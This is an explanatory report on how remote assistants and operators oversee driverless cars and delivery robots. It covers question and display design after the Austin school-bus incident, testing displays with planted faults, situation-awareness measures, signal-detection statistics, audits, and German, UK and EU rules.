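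Waymo has a tool for a similar purpose, with tighter limits. A specially trained assistant can get a stopped car out of a lane on a fast road by prompting it to move a short distance at 2 mph and at fixed steering angles. Waymo told Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training.

### When a vehicle can reject bad advice

The companies' main reply to worries about remote assistance is that the vehicle makes the final decision. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance "that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the assistant's picture was out of date. Waymo said more cautiously that its software "can also reject" suggestions, and gave the example of a car that delayed following a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter that route.

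Markey's office argues that the school bus incident, in which a car followed wrong advice, casts doubt on these assurances. The companies' examples are nearly all about suggested paths, which a vehicle can check against what its cameras and lidar detect, such as a cyclist in the way. But when the advice is an answer to a question, the vehicle may have sent the question because its own evidence was unclear, which leaves it little basis for rejecting the answer. Collision avoidance would not have helped in Austin either, because the road past the bus can be physically clear even when driving on it is illegal and dangerous.

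The safeguards Tesla described to Markey for remote driving include limits on speed and acceleration, and checks of the connection and the vehicle's condition. Tesla didn't mention any check that would stop a remote driver from hitting a fence.

### Designing the request

In Austin, an assistant could release the car with a one-word answer to Waymo's question. The table compares this approach with other ways to handle the same request.

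| Design | How it might have helped in Austin | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | Quick to answer | Hides doubt and makes slips easy |
| Open question, such as "What is the bus doing?" | The assistant has to look for the lights and the stop arms | Slower, and the software must interpret the reply |
| Replay of the last few seconds | Shows lamps flashing and arms swinging out | Takes time and can pass for live video |
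| "Cannot tell" button | The car stays where it is | The car may block the road |
| Second opinion | Another person may notice a slip | Uses twice the staff time |
| Check against the vehicle's sensors | A "No" that contradicts them doesn't release the car | Fails if the sensors missed the signals too |

A yes-or-no question can work if it asks about one visible thing and the buttons show what the car will do. "Are the red lights flashing or is a stop arm out?" is better than the original question because the assistant no longer has to decide what counts as an active signal. The buttons could be labelled "Yes: car waits" and "No: car passes the bus", so that assistants would know which answer sends the car past children.

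An open question is harder to answer without looking. However, a typed reply such as "bus stopped, cars going round" could lead the software to either decision. A short checklist, with items such as "lights flashing", "stop arm out" and "children outside", would keep much of the benefit and give the software definite input.

The replay needs to be short. Five seconds would include several flashes of the lights and help an assistant who has just connected. But if the picture then stays on the last frame, the assistant may mistake it for the live picture. A coloured border and a label such as "Replay: 5 seconds ago" would reduce that risk, and the live picture should stay visible beside the replay.

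A "cannot tell" button is useful only if assistants are not penalized for pressing it. At a company that measures handling time, managers would have to exclude these answers from the average or count them as correct when the picture really was unclear. They also have to decide what the car does after a "cannot tell" answer. Waiting behind a school bus does little harm, because the law requires it anyway, but waiting elsewhere can cause harm. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collected incidents in which stopped vehicles got in the way, including a robotaxi that reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting in Austin. At an emergency scene, "cannot tell" should therefore bring in a more senior assistant at once.

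A second opinion helps less when both assistants see the same picture. If each assistant is wrong once in 100 answers and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only once in 10,000. But if half of the mistakes come from the picture itself, for instance because glare hides the lights, a second assistant who sees the same picture will repeat those mistakes, and both will be wrong about once in 200. The second person should therefore see a different camera or a replay, and should answer before seeing the first person's answer. The extra staff time is easier to justify for school buses than for every request.

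Checking the answer against the vehicle's own evidence would catch some mistakes that two people might share. Suppose the software estimates a 90% chance that a bus's signals are active, and assistants are again wrong once in 100 answers. In 1,000 such cases, the signals are active in 900, and assistants wrongly answer "No" in nine of them. They correctly answer "No" in 99 of the other 100. Nine of the 108 "No" answers, or one in 12, are wrong. That error rate is far too high to let the car drive on, even though the assistants are 99% accurate. If the software had been undecided, at 50%, only one "No" in 100 would be wrong.

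This calculation assumes that the software's estimate is well calibrated and that the assistants' mistakes are unrelated to the software's. Glare could cause both to make mistakes at once. The check can also keep a car stuck when the software is wrong. If the software confidently misclassifies a parked bus as loading, the car would ignore an assistant's correct "No" and stay there, which is the situation remote assistance is supposed to resolve.

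For school buses, a company could combine several of these designs. The car would wait by default. The assistant would see an enlarged live picture of the bus beside a short replay, and answer the question about lights and stop arms with "Yes", "No" or "Cannot tell". After a "No", the car would proceed only if its own sensors had not recently detected flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. If they had, a second assistant would have to check another view. The car would also check the lights and arms again just before moving, because the bus driver might have turned on the lights or extended an arm while the assistant was answering.

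## Testing a display before and during use

A company can check a display against the vehicle's logs, but that doesn't show whether operators notice when something is wrong. To find out, the company has to make the display and the driving software fail on purpose, in a simulator or with recorded drives, and record how its operators respond. Developers should finish their own tests of the model before these trials begin.

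### Setting up the test

For the delivery robot's screen, a test could run in this order:

1. Collect recorded requests from the robots' normal work, including some in darkness, in rain and at busy times. Let the scene keep moving while the operator thinks.
2. Recruit people who do the job, and let them practise with the new screen until their results stop improving.
3. Have every operator use both the new screen and a simpler one, with half of them starting on each.
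4. Plant errors in the software's advice and faults in the display, without telling operators when to expect them.
5. Record whether operators notice each problem, how long they take and what they do about it.
6. Before looking at any results, write down which ones would be good enough to put the screen into service.

The simpler screen is worth testing even if the company doesn't plan to use it. *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* shows why, in an experiment on human-robot teams that compared three styles of communication with a robot that stayed silent. When people and the robot could work fairly independently, average awareness scores were 42, 44 and 47 with the three styles and 18 with the silent robot. Without the silent robot, the researchers would have seen three similar scores and no sign that communicating helped. When the work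 made people and the robot depend on each other more, even the silent robot's partners scored 56, and only one style did significantly better.

Results from routine and surprising situations also need separate analysis. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, 99 people answered questions about a car's behaviour. During surprising events, explanations raised scores for perceiving the situation by 1.29 standard deviations, understanding it by 1.00 and predicting what came next by 0.61. During unsurprising events, they made no significant difference. A test of mostly uneventful trips could have missed the benefit. The researchers conclude that the explanations did no harm on routine drives, but understanding scores on those drives were about half a standard deviation lower with explanations, so a larger study might find harm.

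The planted problems should include all three of the faults that can mislead an operator, as well as plain mistakes by the software.

| Planted problem | How to create it | Sign that the operator noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice on an accurate display | Replay the stop at the pallet, with the plastic sheet classed as solid | Rejects the suggested detour |
| Out-of-date display | Freeze the video for 12 seconds but leave the word "live" | Holds the robot back or reports the fault |
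| Accurate display that is easy to misread | Put a traffic cone a metre in front of the pallet | Sets waypoints that clear the cone |
| Reason that doesn't match the computation | Show "Stopped for pedestrian" when the sheet stopped the robot | Looks for another cause, at the latest when the man has passed |

Tests should also cover network failures and broken sensors. *Sicherer Betrieb fahrerloser automatisierter Fahrzeuge* (Scherwey, 2026) describes Swiss test requirements for remote operation that include both, and a validation process with trials on a test track.

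An operator may stop the robot out of general caution, without noticing anything wrong. The test therefore needs matching trials with no fault, to measure how often operators stop the robot needlessly. It also needs a short question afterwards about why operators chose their answer.

Average reaction times can mislead if they leave out the faults that nobody noticed. Suppose operators notice six of ten frozen pictures on one screen, after an average of 4 seconds, and nine of ten on another, after an average of 6 seconds. The first screen has the faster average, but its operators missed four times as many faults. A safer measure is the share of faults that operators noticed before a deadline, such as the moment the man with the pushchair reaches the gap.

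### Measuring what operators know

If operators miss a fault, the company needs to find out whether they didn't see it, didn't understand it or didn't expect it to matter. Human factors researchers have developed many ways to measure this. The review *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) counted 38 tools and found limited evidence that most of them work.

The best-supported method is the freeze-and-ask test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers pause the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blank the screen and ask the operator questions about all three levels of awareness. For the delivery robot, these could be "Where is the man with the pushchair?", "Why has the robot stopped?" and "What will it do if you don't answer?" The researchers then compare the answers with the simulator's record.

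Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, found that tests of situation awareness detected the difference researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that followed the method properly. Endsley developed SAGAT, one of these tests, so an independent check would be welcome. Published studies may also overstate the success rate, because researchers are less likely to publish a test that found nothing.

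Freeze tests depend on memory. An operator who checks the battery reading whenever it matters may not recall that it was 38%, and doesn't need to. Endsley found no link between SAGAT scores and working memory, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, because even someone with an excellent memory may not bother to memorize what is always on the screen. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* lists six problems with freeze tests. The most obvious practical one is that nobody can freeze a real street. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) therefore explored measuring brain activity as an alternative.

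In a live-question test, someone asks the operator about the situation and times the reply while the work continues and the screen stays visible. The usual version lets operators put off a question until they are ready, so it collects fewer answers from the busiest moments, which designers most need to know about. This version detected expected differences in 64% of studies, and in six of 15 studies it worsened performance or raised workload. None of the 11 studies that checked freeze tests for the same effect found it. A live question can also show operators where to find the answer, since an operator who hears "How old is this picture?" will look at the clock.

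Self-ratings are easy to collect and don't interrupt the task, but most studies have found no significant correlation between the most popular questionnaire and tests of what people know. The ratings can reflect workload as well as confidence, and people who have just done well tend to rate their awareness higher, whether or not they understood the situation. Asking people how confident they are in a particular answer is more useful. In *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection*, McAnally, Morris and Best (2017) asked novices to spot changes on a tactical display and, after each response, to estimate how likely they were to be right. The novices missed some changes, but their estimates were reasonably accurate.

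People use workload scales, such as the NASA Task Load Index, to rate mental demand, time pressure, effort and other aspects of a task. A low score may mean that the screen is easy to use or that the operator has stopped checking it. Workload and awareness are related, but a workload score can't replace a measure of awareness. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people operated uncrewed vehicles on an inspection task, and their awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose.

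Eye tracking records where people looked, but they can look at a frozen clock without realising that it has stopped. Of ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a similar test, only four found a significant correlation. Lighting, glasses and workload can all affect the measurements. Adding other body sensors helps somewhat. In *Multimodal approach to situation awareness classification using physiological sensors*, Shen (2026) reports that brain activity and eye movements helped to predict whether someone had high or low awareness in a study of 31 people, but not whether they could anticipate what came next, which is often what matters for a remote assistant.

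Eye tracking is still useful for finding out why operators missed a planted fault. If they never looked at the readout of the video's age, the designer should move it. If they looked and carried on, a clearer label or more training may help.

### How closely awareness tracks performance

A display that raises awareness scores won't necessarily lead to better decisions. Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, combined 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. The type of task was more strongly associated with awareness than any other influence they examined. Scores from a quiet pavement and a busy junction are therefore not comparable, so two displays need to be tested on the same requests.

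Bakdash and colleagues (2021) collected 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both scores follow a normal distribution, someone in the top half for awareness has about a 58% chance of also being in the top half for performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings people with better awareness may perform slightly worse.

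Endsley is more favourable to the measures and found that both freeze tests and live questions predict performance. The disagreement matters less for a company that measures decisions directly. Operators can understand a scene and still press the wrong button, or misunderstand it and guess correctly. An awareness score can help explain a result, but a company shouldn't use it to decide whether a display is safe enough to use.

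### Comparing two displays

The decision should rest mainly on what operators accept and reject. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that overreliance on language models is a behavior, and that a trust questionnaire measures only an attitude.

Suppose 10% of a system's plans are wrong. With display A, operators accept 95% of the right plans and catch 50% of the wrong ones. With display B, they accept 97% and catch 35%. Over 1,000 plans, the results would be:

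| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted, of 900 | 855 | 873 |
| Right plans rejected, of 900 | 45 | 27 |
| Wrong plans caught, of 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Wrong plans accepted, of 100 | 50 | 65 |
| Correct decisions overall | 90.5% | 90.8% |

Display B has the higher overall accuracy, but its operators accepted 15 more wrong plans. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because 90% of the plans are correct, so someone who accepted every plan without looking at the screen would score 90%.

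Signal detection theory offers a better measure, called sensitivity or d′ ("d-prime"). It shows how well people tell wrong plans from right ones, separately from how willing they are to reject plans in general:

**d′ = z(share of wrong plans rejected) − z(share of right plans rejected)**

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, and 5% gives −1.645.

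- Display A: 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645
- Display B: −0.385 − (−1.881) = 1.496

Sensitivity is therefore about 1.65 with display A and 1.50 with display B. A score of zero would mean that operators rejected right and wrong plans at the same rate. Operators using display B were worse at telling right plans from wrong ones and more inclined to agree with the plans, rejecting 6.2% of them compared with 9.5% for display A.

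Sensitivity doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does. Choosing display A over display B prevents 15 wrong approvals but causes 18 needless rejections, so A is better if a wrong approval does more than 1.2 times as much harm as a needless rejection. For the delivery robot, A is clearly better, because a needless rejection wastes about five minutes and a wrong approval could injure someone. If wrong approvals only wasted a minute or two, B might be better.

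### How many trials are enough

Even a large difference between displays takes many trials to detect. Suppose operators catch 50% of wrong plans with one display and 35% with another. A company would need to show them about 170 wrong plans on each display to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 10% of plans are wrong, operators would have to review about 1,700 plans on each display.

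The company could save time by making more of the plans wrong, but people tend to check unreliable software more closely, as the two-vehicle experiments suggested. A sensible compromise is to use frequent errors when comparing the displays, then test the best one for longer with errors about as rare as in real use.

The figure of 170 also assumes that the trials are independent. Answers from the same operator are not, because an operator who never checks how old the video is will probably miss every frozen picture. Testing 34 operators on five wrong plans each is therefore better than testing five operators on 34 each.

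If operators catch every dangerous plan in 300 independent trials, their true failure rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no failures (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit on the failure rate. At a service whose operators faced 1,000 dangerous plans a year, about ten could still get through. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, too many for most companies to run with people, so for the worst outcomes the vehicle needs a safeguard that works even when the operator is wrong.

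### Recording and auditing answers

Once a display is in use, the company should record what the operator's screen shows. Saving the vehicle's camera feed isn't enough, because the workstation may have frozen, dropped frames or drawn a box in the wrong place. The recording should include the time, the software versions and the operator's answer. The company should store it with the data behind the vehicle's decision. After an incident, investigators should interview the operator the same day if they can.

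Recording operators' screens is affordable, but the files take up a lot of storage. At 5 megabits per second, one screen produces 2.25 gigabytes an hour, so recording 70 screens around the clock would produce almost 4 terabytes a day. A company that couldn't store this for long could keep 30 seconds on either side of each answer and delete the rest after a week. Any company that records screens would also need rules on who can watch the recordings, because they show members of the public and how individual employees work.

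Most wrong answers cause no crash, so they go unnoticed unless someone checks for them. An auditor can judge a random sample of answers using footage from all the vehicle's cameras and what happened next. Auditors who see only the operator's screen would repeat any mistake that the screen caused. The sample has to include plans that operators approved without any trouble, because overreliance is hardest to see in those cases.

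Small audits often miss rare mistakes. If one approval in 200 is wrong, a random sample of 100 approvals has a 61% chance of containing no mistakes. A sample of about 600 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Auditors can improve their chances of finding mistakes by also checking every answer that contradicted the vehicle's sensors or was unusually quick, but they should exclude these extra cases when estimating the overall error rate.

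The company can keep using planted cases after the display enters service. When no real requests are waiting, it can send an operator a recorded one with a known answer, provided the reply can't reach a real vehicle. This keeps errors from becoming so rare that operators stop expecting them, and it lets the company regularly measure how many they catch. Operators should know that the company does this, and managers should use the results to judge the display before judging the operator.

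### Retesting and withdrawing a display

A software update can make a good display misleading even if the display itself doesn't change. Operators may check the new version less if it makes fewer mistakes, or look in the wrong place if it makes different ones. A confidence figure that matched the old model may also be wrong for the new one. Waymo's school bus recall, for example, followed a software update.

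After every update, developers can replay the same set of recorded faults and check automatically that the right warnings appear. They also need to test with operators when the update changes what the screen shows, what the operator can answer, or the kinds of mistake the software makes. Developers should add to the set after each incident, and keep some cases out of it so that they don't just tune the software to pass.

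The company should decide what would make it withdraw a display before anyone has an interest in keeping it. Some faults justify immediate withdrawal, such as an old picture shown as live or a control that doesn't match its label. Other faults need a threshold. Suppose operators caught half of the wrong plans in testing and now face 100 planted wrong plans a month. If their performance hasn't changed, the chance that they catch 40 or fewer is less than 3%, so a result that low should trigger an investigation and a return to the simpler display.

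Withdrawing a display is practical only if operators still know how to use the simpler one, so they need occasional practice with it. The vehicles may have to wait more often or drive in fewer places while operators use the simpler display.

### Standards and law

Official requirements for operator displays range from voluntary advice to exact viewing angles. In the UK, BSI's *Human factors for remote operations of vehicles* (BSI Flex 1887, version 2, January 2025) is guidance with no legal force of its own. It covers people who monitor, assist or drive road vehicles from a distance. BSI limits it to development testing and advanced trials before early deployment, so it wasn't written for a large commercial service. The scope statement for what appears to be the first version covers workstations, training and competence, but excludes on-board safety operators and leaves the technical parameters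 of remote operation to a companion guide.

Germany's rules are binding and much more specific. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025) is in force until the end of November 2030 and applies to remotely driven cars, buses and lorries. It doesn't cover pavement robots or change the separate German law on autonomous vehicles and their technical supervisors.

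A remote driver's screen must show the vehicle's lane and path, the estimated stopping distance, and the current latency. The latency can appear as a number or as an estimated position drawn on the picture. For cars and vans, the forward view must span at least 210 degrees horizontally and 40 degrees vertically. Even in the dark, the picture must allow the driver to identify stationary and moving objects and see where the moving ones are heading. The workstation must also play sound from around the vehicle, with no way to switch it off.

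The ordinance measures latency from the moment the camera takes a picture until the whole picture is on the screen, and adds the time a command takes to reach the vehicle's steering or brakes. If the total exceeds 0.2 seconds, the workstation must alert the driver and show a lower maximum speed:

**New maximum speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ latency in seconds**

At 50 kilometres per hour with a latency of 0.25 seconds, the new maximum speed is 40. The vehicle then covers the same distance during the delay as it would have at 50 with the permitted latency. If the latency is still 0.25 seconds after the vehicle has slowed to 40, the workstation repeats the calculation from that speed and the maximum falls to 32.

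The ordinance also applies to displays already in use. An owner who changes the remote driving system must report the change to the Federal Motor Transport Authority and keep the vehicle off public roads until the authority agrees. The authority must revoke a vehicle's approval if the system no longer meets the requirements, and can suspend the approval during an investigation. Owners must check their remote drivers regularly, by accompanying them, recording their drives or using a simulator, and retrain them after technical changes.

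Owners must store data including the latency throughout each remote drive and other measurements from ten seconds before an incident to ten seconds after it, but they don't have to store a recording of the screen. After a crash, an investigator could therefore find out how late the picture was but might have no record of what it showed. The ordinance also doesn't set a minimum share of display faults that drivers must notice in a test. California, which requires a safety case, comes a little closer to asking for such evidence.

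Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. Among other things, they must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Those are reasonable aims for an operator's display, but the article doesn't apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed most of the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems until December 2, 2027. The law firm VdA gives August 2, 2028 as the date for AI built into products or serving as their safety components.

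Even then, Article 14 won't directly govern most self-driving cars, because the Act as adopted in 2024 doesn't apply it directly to motor vehicles that need EU type approval. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for those vehicles. A pavement robot isn't a type-approved motor vehicle, so its manufacturer would have to check separately whether the Act applies through the rules for machinery.
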